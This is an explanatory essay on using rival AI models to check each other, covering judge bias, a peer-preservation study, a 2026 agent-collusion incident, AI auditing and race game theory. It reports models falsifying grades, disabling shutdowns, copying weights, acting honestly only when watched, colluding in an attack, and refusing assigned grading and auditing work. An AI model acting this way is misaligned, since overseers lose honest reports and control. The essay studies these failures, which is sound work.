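If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how confident each model was.

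They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges had no answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Part of the reason is that a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve high marks. But similarity and marks were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which did have a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

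A judge can favor models similar to itself even if it has no preference for its own output. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will pass any wrong answer it would have given itself and fail any right answer it would have missed, so it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones. In Drexler's ensembles, such a judge would give higher ratings to proposers that resemble it. If the developer kept the highest-rated proposers and replaced the rest, the variety the design relies on might slowly disappear.

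Both groups found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the number they share can still fall. Suppose an older pair of models was wrong together on 100 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 60 of them. If a newer pair is wrong together on 50 questions and gives the same wrong answer to 37 of them (74%), it shares fewer mistakes. But those 37 are harder to catch, since every good model may make them.

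It therefore makes sense to choose a critic by testing it on cases where the first model failed, and the best critic on that test could be a weaker model. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, in 12 pairings, and found that the strong model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which one poor critic without the shared blind spot helped more than five additional good critics did.

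### When honest work would shut down another model

Checking works only if the checker reports the faults it finds. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would do an assigned job honestly when the result would be another model's shutdown. The eight models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

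In the set-up that Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. It either assessed another agent's work or looked after servers that held the other agent's weights. Nobody asked it to protect the other agent. In one scenario, the model had to grade a year of company accounts that showed steady losses. The guidelines called for a C, which meant that the other agent would be switched off.

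The researchers counted four kinds of misconduct: giving a false assessment, disabling the shutdown, copying the other agent's weights to another server, and behaving honestly only when the model believed people were watching. They also varied the history between the two agents. Company records or the model's own stored memory showed that they had worked together well, moderately or badly, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. This is a valuable control because the job stays the same and only the relationship changes.

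All eight models protected the other agent in some way, and they protected trusted partners more. In the most extreme cases, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted partner's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied an agent's weights in up to 97%. The models gave some protection even to agents with a record of being uncooperative. The presence of another agent also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time with another agent present, compared with 1% without one.

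Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open. It often refused the job, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score, because the person in charge learns that no honest assessment has taken place, but it would still leave a competitive design without a checker.

### How far to believe the shutdown experiments

*When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (Axios, 2026) reports several objections from critics. One is that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought the study made the models sound too human, and that it was safer to say they were doing "weird things" that researchers should try to understand. Yujin Potter, a co-author of the study, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that her team had never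 claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect each other.

That reply is fair, but in a competitive design the critic's motive may not matter much at first. A firm loses the same amount of money whether its AI critic stays silent out of loyalty or because it is imitating a loyal fictional character. The motive becomes important later, when someone tries to fix the problem.

The realism of the scenarios is a more serious issue. Google DeepMind researchers had reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the scheming almost vanished. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also tried the weight-copying scenarios in two ordinary software tools for running agents, and Gemini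 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently, so its behaviour did not depend on artificial software. But the story of a doomed colleague was still invented, and a model could recognise it as a test in any software.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main experiments on five of the models. In most scenarios it found an effect in the same direction, with more protection for better partners, but it couldn't confirm the size of the effect. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. A critic could therefore behave differently months after a firm tested it, even if the firm changed nothing.

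The replication also replaced the threatened AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the original researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming others or something like "AI solidarity". The replication favours the general aversion, since solidarity among AIs would not explain why the models protected a human.

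This is good news for people worried about AIs uniting against humans, but it complicates Brin's scheme. The scheme punishes a dishonest system by taking away the kernel it needs to do business, so each informer knows that a successful report may end the other system. In the earlier calculation, an honest report was worth only 10 more than silence, so an informer whose reluctance to cause harm counts for more than 10 stays silent. A reluctance of 30 would raise the necessary reward from over 80 to over 140. For a model that refuses on principle, as Haiku did, no reward may be enough.

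A milder penalty, such as repaying the money, might make reporting easier, but it would do less to deter theft. Alternatively, the checker could report only what happened, and someone else could decide the penalty. That would probably help least with models that can guess the penalty.

Training doesn't clearly remove the problem either. The replication followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But weight copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving honestly only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tested only for weight copying would have thought training was working. However, this is one small model, and within the Qwen3.5 family the larger models generally protected others less than the smaller ones.

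### What changes when betrayal pays

Song's team gave its models a job and offered no reward for exposing another agent. The closest thing to an incentive was the monitoring scenario, in which the model was told it might be retrained or replaced if it disobeyed while people were watching. Models that did the job honestly under observation and protected the other agent in private were responding to consequences, as competitive designs need them to. But they did the job honestly only when people were watching, which shows how those designs could fail.

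The sellers in the vending machine contest profited from betrayal and repeatedly broke their price-fixing truces. But breaking a cartel is different from reporting it. Complaints to the simulated management never led to anything, so the contest doesn't show how often the sellers would have reported one another if reporting had been profitable. Paying for reports also wouldn't stop sellers that keep prices high by watching one another, because they have no agreement for anyone to expose.

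Debate training offers stronger evidence that rewards can overcome any loyalty between copies, since Google DeepMind's critic attacked a copy of itself so aggressively that it made things up. Rewarding AI systems for reports may therefore produce many of them, but keeping those reports honest will be difficult.

Models have occasionally reported wrongdoing without any reward. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might contact law enforcement or the media in test scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong and its instructions encouraged bold action. Those instructions make the behaviour less spontaneous than it sounds. The wrongdoers were also human, and a model willing to report a fraudulent manager might not report another agent, although the replication found that models treat the two similarly when a job is at stake.

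In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation contacted one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The incident did not test Brin's or Drexler's design, so it does not prove that AI systems will side with each other. Almost all of Drexler's conditions for collusion held at once. All or nearly all of the agents were instances of two models from one developer. Their task rewarded them for breaking into test software, so they had nothing to gain by reporting anyone, and many of them shared an interest in fooling the same scoring system.

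The agents' reasoning did show a general inclination to help their peers. One researcher suggested this could come from training, since OpenAI had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Companies have good commercial reasons to teach collaboration, because large jobs need agents that work well together, but the same training may make an agent worse at informing on its peers.

### Using AI to investigate AI

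Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a computing cost of about $400,000, even though roughly 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on Sol.

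The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, and they worried that reading about agents colluding might even have prompted it to. They found no lies, though they weren't confident that they would have spotted one. They did find more mundane faults. Sol made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent's transcript it was reading, a habit that can mislead an investigation even when the auditor isn't trying to protect the culprit.

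Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but Sol's reports alone came to well over a thousand pages. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, which seems right. A second AI auditor from another company would have been an obvious precaution, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Few companies would welcome that.

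In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find misconduct in METR's collection of agent transcripts, some of which human reviewers had labelled for misconduct. With false alarms allowed on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the cases of reward hacking and about 80% of the cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do.

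A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it causes trouble when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 transcripts out of 10,000 contain sandbagging:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad transcripts | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 innocent transcripts | 495 | 9,405 |

The auditor flags 575 transcripts, but only about one in seven is actually bad. Someone has to read all 575, and the auditor still misses 20 bad ones. If each flag led to a fine, as in a scheme that pays informers, most of the fines would go to agents that had done nothing wrong.

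Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works backwards from the flags. If *x* is the true share of bad transcripts, the share that the auditor flags is

0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*)

Setting this equal to 575 out of 10,000, or 5.75%, gives *x* = 1%, which is right. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false alarm rate were really 5.5% and nobody knew, the auditor would flag about 6.2% of transcripts, and the investigators would estimate the rate of misconduct at nearly 1.7%, about two-thirds higher than it was.

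The test also has limits as a guide to hidden misconduct. Most of the sandbagging cases came from researchers who told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its recorded reasoning. A model that decided on its own to hide its abilities might leave different traces. Human reviewers also supplied the labels, so any trick that fooled them counts as innocent behaviour.

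Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have persuaded them, but kept METR's wording so that they could compare results. Such refusals make it harder to use auditors from several companies, because one company's safety training can make its models unavailable for the work. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether auditors go easy on models from their own company.

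### The missing experiment

Each of these studies covers part of what a competitive design needs. The error studies compared many different models but gave them nothing to report. The shutdown experiments gave a model something to report but no reward for doing so. Debate training rewarded criticism, but both sides were the same model. In the audits, nobody's earnings depended on the verdict. None of them combines diverse models, separate owners, rewards for reporting, and violations that the researchers know about in advance.

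The experiment could use the payments agents from earlier. Models from several companies would each work for a different owner, with separate accounts, instructions and memories. The researchers would plant thefts among the agents' transactions, along with legitimate transactions that look suspicious enough to prompt false accusations. Agents would earn money for correct reports and pay a fine for wrong ones, and a thief could offer another agent a share of the proceeds. The researchers could then vary one thing at a time, by giving every owner the same model, removing the reward, or changing the thief's penalty from a refund to a shutdown.

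The experiment should measure separately whether a model notices thefts and whether it reports the ones it notices. Before or after the main run, the researchers could show a fresh copy of each model the same records, with nothing at stake, and ask whether anything looks wrong. One model might spot 80% of thefts and report half of those, while another might spot 40% and report them all. Both would report 40% of thefts, but fixing the first problem requires a better incentive to report, and fixing the second requires a critic with different blind spots.

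Researchers would need nearly 400 planted thefts in each condition to distinguish a 40% reporting rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, and simulated agents can get through that many quickly. The number of truly different models is a harder limit. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, thousands of runs would measure today's models precisely but give much weaker evidence about the models that replace them.

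Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) give one reason why such work is rare in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. Benchmarks rank single models and companies compete for the top rank, so they aren't rewarded for building groups of models that work well together. The paper argues that diverse teams of AI agents would make better discoveries because some members would keep pursuing ideas the majority had abandoned. Its evidence comes mainly from human science and simulations, and a team that is good at finding new ideas might not be good at detecting misconduct.

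The models might also realise that they were in an experiment and report more honestly than usual. Hiding the planted thefts in a real firm's records, with its owner's consent, would make that less likely, but it would also let agents from several companies read the firm's accounts.

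## How racing between developers discourages shared safety designs

The experiment with rival payments agents would need AI models from several companies and rules that all of the companies accepted. A permanent register of agents, or an arena in which companies' systems test one another, would need much more cooperation. Each company would give up time or secrets while its competitors kept working. Researchers have built several models of how developers behave in such a race, and the companies' conduct in 2026 is a reasonable test of those models.

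### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI works with 70% probability and otherwise causes a disaster.

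A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when *µ* is small, a team can win by taking risks.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But its AI also becomes one percentage point riskier in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Lowering safety therefore benefits the team whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams stop at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had chosen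 complete safety, each would still have won half the time, and there would have been no disaster.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ* / (*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

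| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more hostility between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* = 6 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

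Surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know each other's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.5, so a team values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the leader is 0.3 ahead with a safety level of 0.6. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its safety level to 0.3, and would then succeed 30% of the time. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds 60% of the time, so the second team's expected payoff is 0.3 either way. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its precautions and try to win. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

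Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to their model a promise to share exceptional profits. This should have much the same effect as lower enmity between teams, because each team would lose less if another won.

### When both sides would rather slow down

Teams in this model choose once, can't respond to each other, and gain a great deal by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the size of the prize. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race or observe a moratorium. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85 and moves faster than one that pauses. How much the extra speed helps depends on how much luck affects the outcome. On one plausible setting, a country that races while an equally matched rival pauses wins 68% of the time.

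If a country wins safely it gets 1, and if its rival wins safely it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Assuming that only the winner's precautions matter, as in the earlier model, and that the advantage from racing cancels out when both race, the payoffs are:

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (*W* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
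| Loser keeps half (*W* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. In the second row, each country should pause if it expects its rival to pause, and race if it expects its rival to race. There, both can pause without sacrificing anything for the common good, as long as they trust each other to do so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

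Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, and that safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research, their profits grow at 10%. Suppose also that going faster than safety research carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is below 10%, both firms do better by racing, and they can't sustain restraint. Above 10%, both would prefer to slow down, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable between 10% and 20%, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium only above 20%. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, these thresholds would fall to 4% and 8%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier.

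Hidden progress makes it harder. If a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only after a delay, it can build a lead before the rival responds. With future profits discounted at 25% a year and a disaster risk of 11%, restraint survives a delay of about eight months. At a risk of 15% it survives one of about four years. (These are illustrations of the formula, and nobody knows the real values.)

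This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals was harmful. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect cheating and respond. AI companies deal with each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to a shared reporting system. Still, a company might also learn from an arena's weekly rankings that a rival had nearly caught up, and be tempted to skip some tests.

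Both of the more hopeful models assume that the players agree about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which players think their own AI and their rivals' carry different risks. A developer that thinks its own AI would be safer has an extra reason to finish before its rivals. OpenAI's founders reasoned partly this way about Google.

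Real players may not settle on an equilibrium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with leading language models in a game where a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds, and the company that is ahead takes the prize, but each unsafe move it made adds to its risk of a setback. Over ten rounds, a company that made a single unsafe move would finish ahead of one that always played safe. The people played in more varied ways than the language models, which went to extremes. Simulating companies with language models could therefore make a race look more uniform than it would be.

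### When caution helps a company win

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety can also be a commercial advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff, and competitors copy those practices to win the staff back. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

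Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model so that each unit of safety slows a team by one unit but also attracts better recruits, who restore half a unit of speed. Under full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to zero with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five.

The main evidence is Amodei's own account of recruitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that staying ahead to lead by example speeds up the race, which Amodei admits. The mechanism also works best for things a company can claim as its own. A recruit can choose Anthropic for its constitution, but a register that every company joins gives recruits no reason to prefer one company over another.

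### Five developers and a shared register

An in-house safety measure works even if only one company adopts it. OpenAI's review of its coding agents, for example, catches the same faults whether or not Google does anything similar. But a shared register of agents protects hardly anyone until most developers join it.

Suppose there are five developers. Joining the register costs 4, and once four have joined, all five gain 10, including any that stayed out. Each developer's payoff depends on how many of the others join:

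| Others who join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

The situation is stable when nobody has joined, because a lone member would lose 4. It is also stable when four have joined, because the fifth does better by staying out and getting 10, and if one of the four left, the register would fail and the leaver would get 0 instead of 6. It isn't stable when all five have joined, because any one of them would be better off leaving.

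A developer should pay to join only if its membership is likely to be decisive. Suppose it thinks the other developers will decide independently and are each equally likely to join. Joining is then worthwhile only if that probability is between about 68% and 82%. Below that range, the register will probably fail even if the developer joins, and above it, the register will probably succeed without the developer. At 90%, joining brings an expected gain of 2.9 for a cost of 4. Widespread enthusiasm for a shared design can therefore make individual companies less willing to pay for it.

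Racing makes the agreement even harder to sustain. Suppose each member's extra work also loses it 2 in sales to each company outside the agreement. With four members, each now gets 4. A member that leaves gets 6 from the three that remain, even though the register collapses, so an agreement among four companies is no longer stable. It survives only if each member loses no more than 1.5 to each outsider.

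Companies could each promise to join only if three others do, so that nobody pays for a register that fails. That solves the problem of going first, but each company would still prefer to stay out while four others join. Restricting the benefits to members, for instance by having banks refuse unregistered agents, would make staying out less attractive. A fine of more than 4 for staying out would make joining the better choice whatever the others do.

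Reporting rules have a similar problem, since the first company to publish its failures looks worse than those that keep quiet. Such rules could be powerful if they applied to everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the chance that others discover a team's unsafe work and stop using its products. Suppose two teams share a market worth 10 in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost 1, and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each gets 5 − 1 = 4. If only one cuts corners, it gets 6 if undetected and nothing if caught, so it does worse on average than by staying safe once the chance of discovery exceeds a third.

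Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited antitrust exemptions. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive antitrust review, but proposes an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

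Friedman's own proposal would change the payoffs. If a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other AI companies would have to cover the rest, in shares that reflected how risky each was. Suppose the damage is $500 billion and the company responsible can pay $200 billion. A competitor with a 40% share of the remainder would owe $120 billion. If it saw a 1% chance of this happening in a given year, it would have reason to spend up to $1.2 billion that year on prevention, perhaps by joining an inspection scheme. Friedman accepts that companies might be more careless if others shared the cost, and would mostly deal with this by making the company at fault pay everything it can first. The plan also depends on courts holding companies liable, and after a catastrophe, competitors that might have to pay would have a reason to hope that no court found fault.

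### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, in which the leader's caution depends on its lead. A company could also use its competitors as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so.

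In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

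The letter is good evidence that insiders' view of the race largely matches the models, but weaker evidence of what companies would accept, because signing was easy and committed nobody to a particular rule. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, mainly wanted everyone to know that others saw the need to coordinate. That knowledge is useful when developers would cooperate if they expected others to, but it doesn't remove the temptation to be the fifth company.

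In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but said the second needed the whole industry. One would expect this division from the five-developer game.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he didn't expect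 research to slow, only that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities could make restraint harder because it keeps a company's progress hidden from its rivals for longer.

A company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

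The pauses are harder to reconcile with the bleaker models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the middle of August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier looked partly paused without any formal agreement, and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag. (A motor race has officials who punish overtaking.)

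The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days.

These measures are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Anthropic could also keep using its previous model for research during each wait. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that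 nobody outside the company can check the original training date or the delay, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. It also mentions a larger sacrifice. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and, according to Amodei, probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

A company with a lead can slow down without losing it, so Anthropic's delays don't refute Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI's pause fits their model less well, because OpenAI had close competitors at the time. However, its own agents had just broken into another company, which gave it good self-interested reasons to stop them. Fudenberg and Koh would expect any firm to slow down if it thought the danger to its own profits was high enough. The claim that no company will ever slow down alone is therefore too strong. Still, each company chose how long to pause and could resume when it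 liked. A shared register or arena would take that choice away, and neither the essay nor the replies to it committed anyone to one.

### Level rivals have less time

Competitive designs work best with several developers of similar strength, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous. When developers know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.5 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, and tied developers take no precautions.

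A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the opposite danger, that one company could pull far ahead. According to the post, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but if AI begins to speed up its own development, the same few months could become an enormous gap. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a company three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the same company is eight times as capable. Other companies' systems might then be unable to check the leader's, and people might have to rely on the leader's AI for protection from that same AI. Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but the post acknowledges that a tighter race leaves less time for making AI safe and that such a balance would be hard to engineer.

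The conflict is less severe if companies can slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research may wait for the follower to catch up, after which both advance at the pace of that research. The firms are then level and still have time. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing, so an arrangement that reveals progress could reduce both dangers.

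One proposal is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they do. Competitors would then see the leader's progress sooner and could buy a checker as strong as the system it had to check. But attackers could buy the same model, and there would be less time to fix the flaws it finds. A company that wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market would also have to stop using it internally, so it would give up far more by holding the model back than Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

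## What a competitive design costs one company

Even if every developer had to sell its best model, competitors would still have to decide whether to pay to use it as a checker. Suppose a developer's agents write code, run experiments and pay bills. The developer already monitors them with its own models and is considering extra critics, some built by rivals. Each critic would read an agent's work and flag anything suspicious for a person to review. Unlike a shared register, this arrangement doesn't depend on what most other developers do.

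### The bill for one, three and five critics

AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A team therefore costs nearly four times as much as one agent. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But these agents searched for different things in parallel, and none was assigned to check another.

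*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten sets of tasks, all running on GPT-4.1. The single agent used about 23,700 tokens per task. A debate design used 1.39 times as many, and ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.34 times as many. Both were about two percentage points less accurate than the single agent. Three other designs used less than half the single agent's tokens but were seven to nine points less accurate.

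Suppose the developer's agent uses 24,000 tokens per task at $5 per million, which comes to $0.12. A critic reads all of those tokens and writes 2,000 tokens of comments, which costs $0.13. Each critic also wrongly flags 5% of good tasks, independently of the others, and a person spends $5 worth of time on each task that any critic flags.

| Critics | Computing per task | People checking false alarms | Total |
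|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.12 | $0.00 | $0.12 |
| 1 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $0.51 | $0.71 | $1.22 |
| 5 | $0.77 | $1.13 | $1.90 |

Paying people costs nearly twice as much as running the critics. A critic that works out its own answer before reading the agent's would cost about $0.25 instead of $0.13, but it could still save money if it raised fewer false alarms.

Suppose that one task in a thousand contains a fault that would cost $2,000, and that each critic catches 60% of faults. The first critic prevents $1.20 of damage per task and costs $0.38. A second critic, whose misses are unrelated to the first's, prevents another $0.48 and costs $0.37, so it is worth buying too. A third prevents only $0.19 more and costs $0.36, so the developer should stop at two. If a fault cost $20,000, the developer should stop at four, provided the critics didn't miss the same faults.

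Extra critics can also save money by filtering the first one's alarms. The other four could check only the tasks that the first one flags, and a person could step in only if at least one of the four also flags the task. This lowers the total to about $0.32 per task, less than the cost of a single critic, and the system still catches 58% of faults. However, the other four cannot catch any fault that the first critic misses.

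In these calculations, the developer bears the whole $2,000 loss. If outsiders bear more than about two-thirds of it, even the first critic costs the developer more than it saves.

### When extra agents help and when they get in the way

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records from seven popular multi-agent systems and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to the design of the system, 32.3% to poor coordination between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of the work. In one example, a supervising agent kept trying to log in to a phone app with an email address. A second agent had access to instructions that gave the username as a phone number, but never passed this on.

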